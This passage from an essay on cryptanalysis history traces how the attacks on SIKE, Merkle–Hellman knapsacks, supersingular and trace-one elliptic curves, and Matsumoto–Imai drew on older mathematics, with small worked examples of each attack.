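These failures could also count in SIKE's favour. On 9 June 2021, Costello marked the tenth anniversary of SIDH with ten points in its defence, the first of which was "A decade unscathed" (*The Case for SIKE*, 2021). On his title slide, he admitted to "a strong partisan bias" and quoted a doubter, Daniel Apon of NIST, who had called the problem relatively new and asked, "Who knows here?"

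Several of Costello's arguments concerned how hard it is to find a path between two curves. Estimates of the computation needed on ordinary computers had risen over the decade, and quantum computers did not seem to help much. He was right about this, but the extra points meant that someone attacking SIDH never had to solve the general problem, so ten years of work on it was weak evidence that SIDH was secure. Costello also allowed for the danger by proposing the random starting curve as a fallback.

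NIST was cautious about SIKE, although it moved the system to a fourth round of study on 5 July 2022, 25 days before the attack appeared. It had made SIKE an "alternate" candidate in 2020, and did not choose it as one of the four systems it would standardise. SIKE was attractive because it was the most compact system in the competition and relied on different mathematics from most of the others. Even so, the break surprised the people running the process. Dustin Moody, one of the mathematicians leading it, told Quanta Magazine that the attack "came out of the blue".

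### Why the connection was hard to see

The delay was partly due to cryptographers not knowing about the theorem. The title of Kani's paper, about counting curves with elliptic differentials, would not have drawn their attention. Castryck and Decru found the paper only by searching, and they had an attack within days of seeing that the theorem applied.

But the attack needs only one half of Kani's criterion, which is that an isogeny diamond gives a product of two elliptic curves. A short calculation proves this half, so a cryptographer who had never read Kani could have proved it once they had the idea of gluing Bob's curve to another one along the published points.

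The main obstacle seems to have been thinking to apply the theorem. Kristin Lauter is the clearest example, because she had nearly all the relevant background. She helped found isogeny-based cryptography with a 2006 hash function built from supersingular isogenies, and in 2015 she published a paper on genus-2 curves and their Jacobians with Everett Howe, who had published the gluing formulas with two coauthors. "Shame on me for not thinking about it," she told Quanta. Jao called the approach very unexpected because it used more complicated objects to learn about a simpler one.

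Cryptographers had good reason to turn problems about surfaces into problems about elliptic curves, rather than the reverse. *The Supersingular Isogeny Problem in Genus 2 and Beyond*, published by Costello and Smith in 2019, describes an attack on surface-based systems. To find a path between two surfaces, the attacker walks from each one until reaching a product of elliptic curves, then solves the easier problem on the curves. Costello, who helped design SIKE, had therefore thought carefully about how surfaces break down into elliptic curves, but had used this to argue that surfaces are weaker than they look. Surfaces were harder to work with than curves, and nothing suggested that moving a problem from curves to surfaces would make it easier.

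A shortage of people is harder to rule out. SIKE attracted attention through five years in a public competition and a 50,000-dollar prize on its reduced-size challenge, but much of the effort went into estimating how much computation the path search would take. Few people studied the extra points. Petit worked on the attacks of 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021, and Martindale and Panny worked on the last two and on the list of failures. All three contributed again within weeks of the break. Martindale co-discovered the second attack, Panny wrote code for it, and Castryck credits Petit, Oudompheng and Wesolowski with a way to skip the guessing.

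Others took up the attack quickly, which suggests that a lack of mathematical skill had not delayed its discovery. Doge Protocol posted the news to NIST's public mailing list on 30 July (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Fourteen minutes later Jao, who had evidently read the paper already, called the result "legitimate, and very impressive". He still hoped that a random starting curve might save SIKE, though he warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Robert's attack ruled this out in under two weeks.

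More cryptanalysts would probably have shortened the wait, but only if some of them understood both abelian surfaces and SIDH. Another dozen people estimating the running time of path searches would have changed little. The best explanation for the delay is therefore that nobody had seen how to connect abelian surfaces to the elliptic curves in SIDH. The connection was harder to find because Kani's paper was unfamiliar, and few people had the background to look for it.

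### Two attacks nine days apart

*An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022) was posted nine days after Castryck and Decru's attack, and Robert credits both papers as independent sources of the idea. When two teams reach the same idea at almost the same time, after eleven years in which nobody did, the idea has usually become easier to find.

But the two teams were connected. Maino had been an intern in Castryck and Decru's research group at KU Leuven, and a footnote by Maino and colleagues says that his project with them used "similar underlying ideas". They thank Castryck and Decru for hosting him and say that the visit led to the collaboration behind the paper. The close timing of the two papers is therefore better evidence about one research group and its visitors than about cryptography as a whole. The second team probably also hurried once the first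 paper was out, which would explain the nine-day gap and the error that Maino and Martindale had to correct in their matrix.

Maino and Martindale may have relied less on Kani. In their slides for a talk on 10 August, they state their main theorem about products of elliptic curves and list three references, none of them to Kani. The later joint paper credits the criterion to him. A reference list in slides is thin evidence, but it fits the view that anyone who had thought of gluing the curves could re-derive the theorem.

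SIDH would probably have been broken within months anyway if Castryck and Decru had not posted their paper. It lasted eleven years, but for much of that time few people in isogeny cryptography worked with surfaces. That changed in about 2018 and 2019, and Decru had the idea behind the attack a year or so later. The break came perhaps three or four years after people who knew SIDH started working with surfaces.

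### Kani's theorem as a building tool

Maino and colleagues hoped that their faster method would have constructive uses, and others soon found them. The talk *Breaking SIKE* (2023) calls a new way to write down an isogeny the most important by-product of the attack. Until then, people usually described an isogeny of large degree by listing its small steps, which works only if the degree has no large prime factor. Now it is enough to give the degree d and the images of two basis points of the N-torsion, provided N has only small prime factors and is larger than 2√d.

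If N is larger than 2√d, two isogenies of degree d that agree on all the N-torsion points must be the same. Their difference sends all N² of those points to 0, so it is either zero everywhere or has degree at least N². But the difference of two isogenies of degree d has degree at most 4d, which is less than N², so it must be zero. In the toy example, β has degree 27, and its values on the 16-torsion determine it because 16 is larger than 2√27, which is about 10.4. Kani's construction, in Robert's higher-dimensional form, then makes it possible to compute the isogeny at other points.

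Some designers tried to rescue SIDH by hiding this information. *M-SIDH and MD-SIDH* describes variants that mask the published points or the degree but need much larger keys. In 2023 Andrea Basso, Maino and Pope used the attack in an encryption scheme called FESTA. The receiver uses a private key to remove a mask from the published points, then decrypts by running the attack on the sender's isogeny.

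The construction has mattered most for digital signatures. Moody wrote in the Doge Protocol thread on 11 August 2022 that NIST did not intend to call for new key-exchange schemes to replace SIKE, but it was about to call for signatures. *Whatever Happened To Isogenies?* (Asecuritysite, 2023) describes SQIsign, which dates from 2020, as the only isogeny-based entry. A SQIsign signer answers a challenge by producing an isogeny that only someone with the private key could find. In the original version, the isogeny's degree had to be a power of a small prime, which made the isogeny long and signing slow.

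SQIsignHD, which Dartois, Leroux, Robert and Wesolowski proposed in 2023, drops this requirement. The signer can choose a much shorter isogeny of almost any degree and describe it by its values at a few points. Signing became far faster and signatures shrank to 109 bytes, but the verifier had to compute an isogeny in dimension four. In 2024 several groups found ways to verify in dimension two. NIST moved SQIsign to the second round of its signature competition that October, and the team rebuilt its entry around two-dimensional isogenies. At the lowest security level, the new version's signatures take 148 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature that NIST had already standardised. The new version draws partly on SQIsign2D-West, whose designers include Maino, Pope, Robert and Wesolowski, who had all worked on the attacks, and De Feo, who had co-invented SIDH.

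## Was lattice reduction lying unused before the knapsack system fell?

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published their knapsack cryptosystem in 1978, a year after RSA, and Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, broke its basic version in 1982. Most of the attacks that followed used lattice reduction. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and lattice reduction replaces that basis with one made of shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors. Mathematicians had studied short lattice vectors since the eighteenth century. Unlike the break of SIKE, however, the knapsack attacks mostly did not come from somebody finding the right piece of old mathematics, although one old tool would have been enough to break the basic system.

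### An easy problem in disguise

The knapsack problem, also called subset sum, is to find which of a list of whole numbers (the weights) add up to a given total s. The best general method Odlyzko knew of when he wrote *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* splits the n weights into two halves. It lists every sum of weights from the first half, lists s minus each sum from the second half, and looks for a number on both lists. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^50 for 100 weights, which is 36 years at a microsecond per step. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for all its instances would give fast methods for a large class of problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades without success.

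To encrypt a message of n bits, the sender takes the receiver's n public weights, adds up the ones that correspond to 1s in the message, and sends the total. An eavesdropper then faces a knapsack problem. The receiver would face the same problem without a shortcut. Merkle and Hellman used a superincreasing sequence as the shortcut, in which each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights before it.

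If the weights are 3, 5, 11 and 23 and the total is 37, the 23 must be in the sum, because the other three add up to only 19. That leaves 14, so the 11 must be in too, which leaves 3. The 5 is too big, so the last weight is the 3.

The receiver keeps this sequence secret and publishes a disguised version. They choose a secret modulus M, larger than the sum of the weights, and a secret multiplier W that shares no factor with M. They multiply each weight by W and keep the remainder after dividing by M. With M = 101 and W = 37, the sequence 3, 5, 11, 23 becomes 10, 84, 3, 43. (A real user also shuffles the weights.) The message 1011 encrypts to 10 + 3 + 43 = 56.

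To decrypt, the receiver multiplies by 71, which undoes the multiplication by 37 because 37 × 71 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101. Here 56 × 71 is 3976, which leaves remainder 37, so the receiver has the same easy problem as above, and the answer is 1011.

According to Odlyzko, the knapsack system with 100 weights could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus. However, its public key was about 20,000 bits long, compared with 1,000 for RSA. With n weights, the secret weights usually ranged from about 2^n to about 2^(2n), so a system with 100 weights had public numbers about 200 bits long. Users who wanted more protection could repeat the disguise with a new modulus and multiplier each time, which gave the iterated version of the system.

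Odlyzko recalls that experts were suspicious of knapsacks from the moment Merkle and Hellman proposed them. Encryption is just addition, so whether the total is odd or even reveals something about the message. NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, whereas every Merkle–Hellman key is a disguised easy instance. But there were also arguments in the system's favor. Shamir, who later broke it, argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor was as difficult as solving general knapsack problems.

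### Shamir's attack

Write U for the number that undoes the multiplier, which is 71 in the example. Multiplying a public weight a by U and dividing by M leaves the secret weight b as remainder, so aU = kM + b for some whole number k. Dividing both sides by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

The right-hand side is small, so every fraction k/a is close to the same secret number U/M. In the example, U/M is 71/101, or about 0.7030, and the four fractions are about 0.7000 (7/10), 0.7024 (59/84), 0.6667 (2/3) and 0.6977 (30/43).

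At full size the agreement is much closer. The five smallest secret weights are at most about 2^n, while M and the public weights are about 2^(2n). Their fractions therefore lie within about 2^(−3n) of U/M, and within about the same distance of each other. If k₁/a₁ and k₂/a₂ are two of these fractions, the products k₁a₂ and k₂a₁ are each about 2^(4n) but differ by at most about 2^n. Very few choices of the five numerators satisfy all these conditions, and usually only the right one does.

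The attacker knows the public weights and has to find five whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. This is integer programming, which is NP-complete when the number of variables is unlimited. But Hendrik Lenstra, a number theorist at the University of Amsterdam, had recently proved that a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed number of variables, and Shamir saw that five were enough.

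In *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, Lenstra explains his method by asking whether a triangle in the plane contains a point with whole-number coordinates. Long, thin triangles are difficult because they can pass near very many such points without containing any. Lenstra stretches the plane until the triangle is equilateral. This turns the square grid of whole-number points into a slanted lattice, and he finds a basis for it that is as short and as nearly perpendicular as possible. If the triangle is large compared with that basis, it must contain a lattice point. Otherwise, at most three of the lattice's parallel lines cross the triangle, and he can check each one separately. With more variables, the lines become higher-dimensional slices, and each slice leaves a problem with one fewer variable.

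Shuffling hides which public weights correspond to the five smallest secret ones, but there are only about n^5 ordered choices of five weights, so the attacker can in principle try them all.

Once the attacker knows the k's, they know U/M closely enough to decrypt messages. In the example, any fraction strictly between 26/37 and 64/91 works, including 45/64. Multiplying the public weights 10, 84, 3, 43 by 45 and taking remainders after division by 64 gives 2, 4, 7, 15, which is a different superincreasing sequence from the receiver's. The same steps turn the encrypted message, 56, into 56 × 45 = 2520, with remainder 24 = 15 + 7 + 2, so the attacker reads 1011, as the receiver does.

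In August 1982, *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem. Lenstra wrote his article partly to correct this claim, because the attack works only on knapsacks with this kind of hidden structure. Shamir's proof also required the encrypted message to be less than twice as long as the original. Lagarias removed this restriction by proving that, for any fixed ratio between the two lengths, a version of the attack breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of the keys, where c depends only on the ratio.

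The attack proved that the basic system was insecure, but it was still a theoretical result. The running time of Lenstra's method is a polynomial of high degree, and neither Lenstra nor Odlyzko knew of anyone who had implemented it. Decrypting messages in practice required a better tool.

### What was old and what was new

Joseph-Louis Lagrange in 1773 and Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1801 already knew how to find the shortest vector of a lattice in the plane, although they wrote about quadratic forms rather than lattices. Around 1850 Charles Hermite proved that a lattice in any dimension n contains a non-zero vector whose squared length is at most

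(4/3)^((n−1)/2) · D^(2/n),

where D, the determinant, is the volume of the cell that the basis vectors span. Hermann Minkowski gave better bounds in the 1890s.

A theorem like this guarantees that a short vector exists. To break a knapsack, the attacker must find the vector itself in a reasonable time, possibly in a hundred dimensions. Nobody had an algorithm guaranteed to do this until 1982.

*Factoring Polynomials with Rational Coefficients* (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982), a preprint dated March of that year, presented a lattice reduction algorithm. It soon became known as LLL, after its inventors, the brothers Arjen and Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász. They wanted it to factor polynomials. Their method first finds an approximate factor by working modulo a power of a prime. The polynomials compatible with that approximate factor form a lattice, and the true factor is a short vector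 in it because its coefficients are relatively small.

LLL also came directly out of the integer programming work that Shamir used. Lenstra's original method needed a reduced basis, but his way of finding one was efficient only in a fixed number of dimensions. Lovász found a replacement that stayed efficient as the dimension grew.

The algorithm works on a basis b₁, …, bₙ. Write bᵢ* for the part of bᵢ that is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, and μᵢⱼ for the number of copies of bⱼ* that bᵢ contains, which is usually a fraction. As Lenstra and colleagues set it out, the procedure starts at k = 2 and repeats three steps:

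1. Size reduction: round μ for bₖ and its neighbour bₖ₋₁ to the nearest whole number, and subtract that many copies of bₖ₋₁ from bₖ. Afterwards this μ lies between −1/2 and 1/2.
2. Swap condition: compare the parts of bₖ and bₖ₋₁ that are perpendicular to b₁, …, bₖ₋₂. If the squared length of the first is less than 3/4 of that of the second, swap the two vectors, go back one place (but not below k = 2), and return to step 1.
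3. If there is no swap, size-reduce bₖ against the remaining earlier vectors, then move on to k + 1. Stop after the last vector.

In the plane, step 2 just compares the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose the algorithm starts with (8, 11) and (11, 16), whose squared lengths are 185 and 377. The second contains about 1.43 copies of the first, so the algorithm subtracts one copy, which leaves (3, 5). Its squared length is 34, which is below 3/4 of 185, so the algorithm swaps the vectors. Now (8, 11) contains about 2.32 copies of (3, 5). Subtracting two leaves (2, 1), with squared length 5, so the algorithm swaps again. (3, 5) contains 2.2 copies of (2, 1), and subtracting two leaves (−1, 3). Its squared length is 10, which is more than 3/4 of 5, so the algorithm stops with the basis (2, 1) and (−1, 3).

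The factor 3/4 makes the algorithm provably fast. For each i from 1 to n − 1, take the squared volume of the cell spanned by the first i vectors, and multiply these numbers together. If the basis has whole-number coordinates, the product is a positive whole number. Every swap multiplies it by less than 3/4, and size reduction doesn't change it. (In the plane, the product is the squared length of the first vector, which went from 185 to 34 to 5.) Since the product can't fall below 1, the number of swaps is limited. If B is a bound on the squared lengths at the start, the algorithm takes on the order of n⁴ log B arithmetic operations. If it swapped for any improvement at all, the product might shrink by almost nothing each time, and this argument would give no useful limit.

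The same factor makes LLL's guarantee weak. When the algorithm stops, the squared length of each bᵢ* is at least half that of the one before it, since 3/4 − (1/2)² = 1/2. Every non-zero lattice vector is also at least as long as the shortest bᵢ*, so the squared length of b₁ is at most 2^(n−1) times that of the shortest vector in the lattice. In 5 dimensions, b₁ is at most 4 times as long as the shortest vector, but in 100 dimensions the guarantee allows a factor of about 2^50. In practice LLL usually does far better, and Odlyzko notes that in low dimensions it usually finds the shortest vector.

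Lenstra and colleagues used Hermite's bound, an old result they took from a textbook, to prove that their algorithm stops on lattices with arbitrary real coordinates. Their advance was to look for a fairly short vector instead of the shortest one, and to prove that a computer can find one in polynomial time.

### From integer programming to short vectors

Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, was using LLL against knapsacks by the time of the Crypto 82 conference in Santa Barbara in August 1982. He attacked a variant by Ron Graham and Shamir that hides the easy sequence in the middle digits of larger secret weights. He searched for a short lattice vector rather than solving an integer programming problem as Shamir had.

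The change of method also makes Shamir's attack practical. The attacker is looking for whole numbers k₁, …, k₅ that make k₁a₂ − k₂a₁ and the three similar differences unusually small. Consider the lattice with the basis

```
(λ, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅)
(0, a₁, 0,  0,  0)
(0, 0,  a₁, 0,  0)
(0, 0,  0,  a₁, 0)
(0, 0,  0,  0,  a₁)
```

where λ is a scaling factor of about 2^(−n). Taking k₁ copies of the first vector and subtracting k₂, k₃, k₄ and k₅ copies of the others gives a vector whose last four entries are exactly those differences. For n = 100, all five entries are at most about 2^100. The determinant is about 2^700, so one would expect the shortest vector of an ordinary lattice of this kind to have a length of around 2^140. The vector the attacker wants is therefore about 2^40 times shorter than chance would produce, and LLL in five dimensions is off by a factor of 4 at most.

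### The low-density attack

The attacks described so far rely on the superincreasing sequence behind the public weights. In 1983, Lagarias and Odlyzko's *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems* used LLL without relying on how the receiver made the key. Ernest Brickell found another such attack the same year.

Lagarias and Odlyzko build a lattice from the public weights and the encrypted message. For the weights 10, 84, 3, 43 and the total 56, the basis is

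```
(1, 0, 0, 0, −10)
(0, 1, 0, 0, −84)
(0, 0, 1, 0,  −3)
(0, 0, 0, 1, −43)
(0, 0, 0, 0,  56)
```

Adding the first, third, fourth and fifth vectors gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The first four entries are the bits of the message, and the last is zero because 56 − 10 − 3 − 43 = 0. The squared length of this vector is only 3, whereas the basis vectors have squared lengths from 10 to 7,057.

The lattice has determinant 56, so Hermite's bound guarantees a non-zero vector with squared length at most (4/3)² × 56^(2/5), or about 8.9. This nineteenth-century theorem doesn't identify the vector, but LLL finds one. When LLL runs on this basis in the order shown, the first swaps produce relations such as (0, 0, 1, 0, −3) and (0, −1, −1, 2, 1). The tenth swap puts (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) in first place, where it stays because no non-zero vector in this lattice is shorter.

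Whether the message is the shortest vector depends on the size of the weights. The density of a knapsack is

n / log₂(largest weight),

which for the example is 4/log₂ 84, or about 0.63. Large weights give a low density and make the attack easier.

A rough count shows why. The attacker can assume that at most half of the message bits are 1, since otherwise they can look for the zeros instead. The message vector then has squared length at most n/2. About 2^(1.547n) vectors of n whole numbers are that short, and a random one produces a zero in the last coordinate with probability about 1 divided by the largest weight. So one expects no competing vector if the largest weight exceeds 2^(1.547n), which corresponds to a density below 1/1.547, or 0.6463. The basic Merkle–Hellman system, with public weights of about 2^(2n), has a density of about 0.5.

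In 1992 *Improved low-density subset sum algorithms* described two changes to the lattice, either of which raises the threshold to 0.9408. One replaces the zeros in the last basis vector with −1/2. In the example, the vector to find becomes (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0), whose squared length is 1 instead of 3. In general its squared length is n/4, and there are far fewer competing vectors of that length.

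Both thresholds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector in a lattice, which LLL doesn't guarantee. Using LLL's proven bound, Lagarias and Odlyzko could show only that the attack works when the n weights are on the order of 2^(n²). For 100 weights, each weight would be thousands of bits long, compared with about 200 bits in a Merkle–Hellman key. Joux and Węgrzycki are still trying to narrow this gap in *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm for Average-Case Subset Sum*. In practice, LLL outperformed its proven bound so clearly that Odlyzko advised designers to assume that attackers can find shortest vectors.

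Some designers did something like this. Chor and Rivest's *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985) points out that the low-density attack might apply to any knapsack system, because the attack does not rely on how the key was made. One of their suggested parameter sets has 197 weights of about 183 bits, which gives a density of about 1.08. The system remained unbroken until 1998, when Serge Vaudenay broke it by other means.

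### Brickell and the iterated system

Repeating the disguise had seemed a natural defence for Merkle and Hellman's system. After a second multiplication with a new modulus, Shamir's fractions no longer lead directly to a superincreasing sequence. Adleman proposed an attack on the iterated system too, and Brickell, Lagarias and Odlyzko examined it in 1983. Lagarias also found that iterated keys still contain fractions that agree much more closely than expected by chance, and he outlined an attack on keys made with two rounds of multiplication. In 1984 Brickell broke the system with multiple rounds.

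Adding rounds, the obvious repair, also lowers the density and so moves the system further into the range of the low-density attack. Each new modulus has to be larger than the sum of the weights from the round before. With 100 weights, that makes it roughly 50 times larger than the previous modulus, so every round adds between five and six bits to the weights. Ten extra rounds would take the weights from about 200 bits to about 256 and reduce the density from 0.5 to about 0.39.

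### How long had the break been waiting?

Merkle and Hellman's paper appeared in 1978, before Lenstra's method and LLL. For attacks that used either algorithm, the waiting time therefore starts when that algorithm appeared.

| Attack | Latest ingredient | Attack made public | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir, basic system | Lenstra's integer programming, about 1981 | spring 1982 | about a year or less |
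| Adleman, Graham–Shamir variant | LLL, March 1982 | August 1982 | five months |
| Lagarias and Odlyzko, low density | LLL, March 1982 | 1983 | one to two years |
| Brickell, iterated system | LLL, March 1982 | 1984 | about two years |

The date for Lenstra's method is the least certain. The journal version came out in 1983, after the attack, but the LLL preprint of March 1982 already describes its algorithm as an improvement on one in the integer programming paper, so that paper was circulating by then. For Shamir's attack, the table uses the date he announced it. The version in the Crypto 82 proceedings is Shamir (1983), *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*, and the full journal paper, Shamir (1984), followed that September.

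Judging by these dates, lattice reduction was not lying unused. Lagrange's work was 209 years old in 1982, but it covered only the plane, and the theorems of Hermite and Minkowski showed that short vectors exist without giving an attacker a practical way to find them. Cryptanalysts took up the algorithms they needed within months of seeing them. With SIKE, by contrast, the formulas needed to run the attack were older than the system.

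One serious objection to this account is that every ingredient for breaking the basic system, as people actually proposed to use it, was available from the day the system appeared. Odlyzko mentions that at the usual parameters, Shamir's attack also works with continued fractions, which are simpler than Lenstra's algorithm and more effective. Wiener later used the same eighteenth-century tool against RSA. By that measure, the break was possible for about four years before anyone found it, or six counting from 1976, the year from which Shamir dates the question of the system's security.

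During those years, people had not noticed that all the fractions k/a lie close to U/M. Several researchers then noticed this, or nearly did, at about the same time. Odlyzko credits many of the crucial observations to Eier and Lagger, who spoke at a meeting in Germany at the end of March 1982, and to Desmedt, Vandewalle and Govaerts, who presented theirs in France that June. It is hard to say whether Lenstra's theorem helped prompt the discovery. The theorem may have encouraged Shamir to look for a problem with few variables, which he knew he could then solve. If so, the new algorithm sped up the break, even though an older one would have been enough.

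The four-year figure also depends on the size of the secret weights. If Merkle and Hellman's users had chosen weights between about 2^(2n) and 2^(3n) instead of between 2^n and 2^(2n), the keys would have been longer, but the continued-fraction attack would have failed. An attacker would then have had to wait for Lenstra's algorithm or LLL.

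## How many other breaks drew on older results?

For eleven more breaks, dated in the same way as those of SIKE and the knapsack system, the wait ranged from almost nothing to seventeen years. Several of these figures depend on what counts as an ingredient. Two of the eleven, both attacks on elliptic curves, are worth following in detail.

### Logarithms on curves and in finite fields

In 1985 Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed building public-key systems on an elliptic curve, without isogenies. Each user publishes two points, P and Q = xP, and keeps the whole number x secret. Finding x from P and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. If P has n different multiples, the best general methods take about √n operations, so an attacker needs about 2^80 operations when n is 160 bits long.

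The same problem exists in a finite field, where the attacker knows g and y = g^x and wants x. There the attacker can use a faster method called index calculus. Take the remainders after division by 83, with g = 2 and y = 31. Two powers of 2 happen to factor into small primes:

2^7 = 45 = 3²·5 and 2^17 = 15 = 3·5.

Comparing exponents, which repeat every 82 here, gives two linear equations for the logarithms of 3 and 5. The solutions are 72 and 27. The attacker then multiplies 31 by powers of 2 until the result also factors. Since 31·2^4 = 81 = 3^4, x + 4 must equal 4·72 modulo 82, so x = 38.

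Maurice Kraitchik developed this method in the 1920s, according to *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008). It needs small elements, like 3 and 5 here, from which many of the others can be built. Miller argued in 1985 that an elliptic curve has far too few small points for this, and that was the main reason for using curves.

### The pairing attack

Menezes, Vanstone and Okamoto (1991), in *Reducing Elliptic Curve Logarithms to Logarithms in a Finite Field*, avoided this obstacle by moving the problem off the curve. They used the Weil pairing, the function from Kani's criterion that assigns an n-th root of 1 to two n-torsion points. These roots lie in a finite field, and the pairing turns addition on the curve into multiplication there:

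e(P + R, S) = e(P, S)·e(R, S), and therefore e(xP, S) = e(P, S)^x.

For a curve over a field of q elements, Shikata, Zheng and colleagues (2000), in *Realizing the Menezes-Okamoto-Vanstone (MOV) Reduction Efficiently for Ordinary Elliptic Curves*, set out the attack in four steps:

1. Find the smallest k for which the field of q^k elements contains the coordinates of all the n-torsion points.
2. Find an n-torsion point S for which α = e(P, S) is not 1 (n is prime).
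3. Compute β = e(Q, S).
4. Solve β = α^x in the field of q^k elements, using index calculus.

The number k is called the embedding degree. When n does not divide q − 1, as is usual, k is the smallest positive integer for which n divides q^k − 1. For most curves, k is so large that nobody could write down an element of the bigger field. But Menezes and colleagues showed that k is at most 6 for supersingular curves and gave an efficient way to find S on them.

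Early papers often used the curve y² = x³ − x over the remainders modulo p, where p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. It has exactly p + 1 points, which made it convenient for examples. With p = 43 it has 44 points, including a subgroup of 11. Since 11 doesn't divide 42 but does divide 43² − 1 = 1848, the embedding degree is 2. For a 160-bit p, the attacker can replace a search of about 2^80 steps with a much easier logarithm in a 320-bit field. Koblitz and colleagues recall that researchers who had used such curves for convenience later regretted it.

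André Weil introduced the pairing in 1940, but the known formula was a ratio of two polynomials whose degrees grow exponentially with the length of the input, as Miller (2024) explains in *Short Programs for Functions on Curves*. In a manuscript dated 6 May 1986, *Short Programs for functions on Curves*, Miller (1986) showed how to evaluate the pairing without writing the polynomials down. The pairing depends on a function with an n-fold zero at a point P. If a function has an m-fold zero at P, squaring it, multiplying by the equation of a tangent line and dividing by that of a vertical line gives a function with a 2m-fold zero at P. For a 160-bit n, this takes about 160 doublings.

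Miller was already trying to connect elliptic-curve logarithms with those in finite fields, in response to a challenge from Manuel Blum. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rejected the paper. Miller then sent copies to people he thought would be interested, including Scott Vanstone, who used the algorithm in the attack. The attack appeared at STOC on 6–8 May 1991, five years after the date on the manuscript.

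It is hard to say when Miller's algorithm became public. Hendrik Lenstra mentioned it in a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1986, and Burt Kaliski used it in his MIT doctoral thesis of 1988. Miller published an extended version only in 2004, in *The Weil Pairing, and Its Efficient Calculation*. The wait was therefore about five years for people who had the manuscript and about three for those who had only the thesis.

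### The attack on trace-one curves

The pairing attack gave designers a reason to avoid supersingular curves. One alternative that seemed safe was a curve over the integers modulo a prime p with exactly p points, called an anomalous or trace-one curve. Because p is prime, the group cannot be split into smaller groups and attacked piece by piece. The pairing attack does not apply either, because p never divides p^k − 1 for any positive integer k. Atsuko Miyaji proposed such curves for practical use at the Auscrypt conference in 1992.

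Elliptic curves of trace one turned out to be the weakest of all. *The Discrete Logarithm Problem on Elliptic Curves of Trace One* (Smart, 1999) finds the secret number m in Q = mP with an ordinary division. It first moves the points to the p-adic numbers, which extend a remainder modulo p with more base-p digits. The attack needs only one extra digit, so the attacker can calculate modulo p².

Smart's example is the curve

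y² = x³ + 39x² + x + 41

modulo 43, which has 43 points. The public points are P = (0, 16) and Q = (10, 36).

The attacker extends each point by a base-43 digit, keeping x and adding a multiple of 43 to y so that the equation also holds modulo 43² = 1849. This gives P′ = (0, 16 + 20·43) and Q′ = (10, 36 + 40·43). The relation Q = mP may not hold for the extended points, so Q′ − mP′ is some unknown point R. But R is 0 modulo 43, because the original relation holds there.

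Next the attacker multiplies everything by 43. The original curve has 43 points, so 43 times any of them is 0. The points 43P′ and 43Q′ are therefore 0 to one digit, but their next digit still contains information. R was already 0 to one digit, so multiplying it by 43 makes it 0 to two digits, and it drops out of the calculation.

For points this close to 0, the map

ψ(x, y) = −x/y

turns addition on the curve into ordinary addition, to two digits. It is the start of a series called the p-adic elliptic logarithm. Applying it gives

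ψ(43P′) = 19·43 and ψ(43Q′) = 3·43.

43Q′ and m·43P′ agree to two digits, so 3 = 19m modulo 43. The solution is m = 16, because 19·16 = 304 = 7·43 + 3.

This works only because the number of points equals p, so multiplying by p both brings the points close to 0 and removes the error. On a curve with N points, the attacker would have to multiply by N to bring the points close to 0. If p doesn't divide N, the second digit of R, which the attacker doesn't know, stays in the equation.

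Nearly all the work is in computing pP′ and pQ′, which takes a number of additions proportional to the number of digits in p. For a 160-bit prime, this means a few hundred additions, while the general methods need about 2^80 operations. The attack fails for one in p choices of extension, in which case the attacker picks another.

Smart submitted his paper on 9 December 1997. After announcing the attack on the internet, he learned that Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki in Japan, and Igor Semaev in Russia, had found roughly the same method. Semaev had submitted his paper, *Evaluation of discrete logarithms in a group of p-torsion points* (1998), to *Mathematics of Computation* on 30 August 1995, but it took over two years to appear. Smart's and Semaev's papers are each four pages long, and both cite Joseph Silverman's 1986 textbook on elliptic curves. Semaev also cites a 1958 lecture by Jean-Pierre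 Serre.

Anyone with Silverman's book could have written those pages in 1986, a year after Miller and Koblitz proposed elliptic-curve cryptography, which would make the wait eleven years. But trace-one curves are rare, and there was little reason to study them before Miyaji's proposal, so five years seems fairer. Semaev needed less than three years, and the journal's delay accounts for much of the rest.

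### Nine more breaks

**Matsumoto–Imai.** Tsutomu Matsumoto and Hideki Imai presented an encryption scheme in 1988 whose public key is a list of quadratic polynomials. Behind the polynomials is the map Y = X^(1 + r), where r is a power of q and X and Y are elements of an extension of the field of q elements. The user hides this map with two secret linear changes of coordinates. Patarin (1995), in *Cryptanalysis of the Matsumoto and Imai Public Key Scheme of Eurocrypt’88*, broke it with linear algebra. Raising both sides to the power r − 1 and multiplying by XY gives

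X·Y^r = Y·X^(r²).

In such a field, raising to a power of q is a linear operation on the coordinates, so this equation is linear in X once Y is known. The secret changes of coordinates don't alter that. The attacker encrypts many messages of their own, solves for the coefficients of the hidden equations, and then substitutes the ciphertext they want to read. Patarin estimates that this takes about m²n⁴ log n computations for a message of mn bits, or roughly 2^24 if m = 8 and n = 16. All of this mathematics was already known in 1988, seven years before the attack. Patarin also remarks that nobody had published an attack on the scheme before, which may mean few people had tried.

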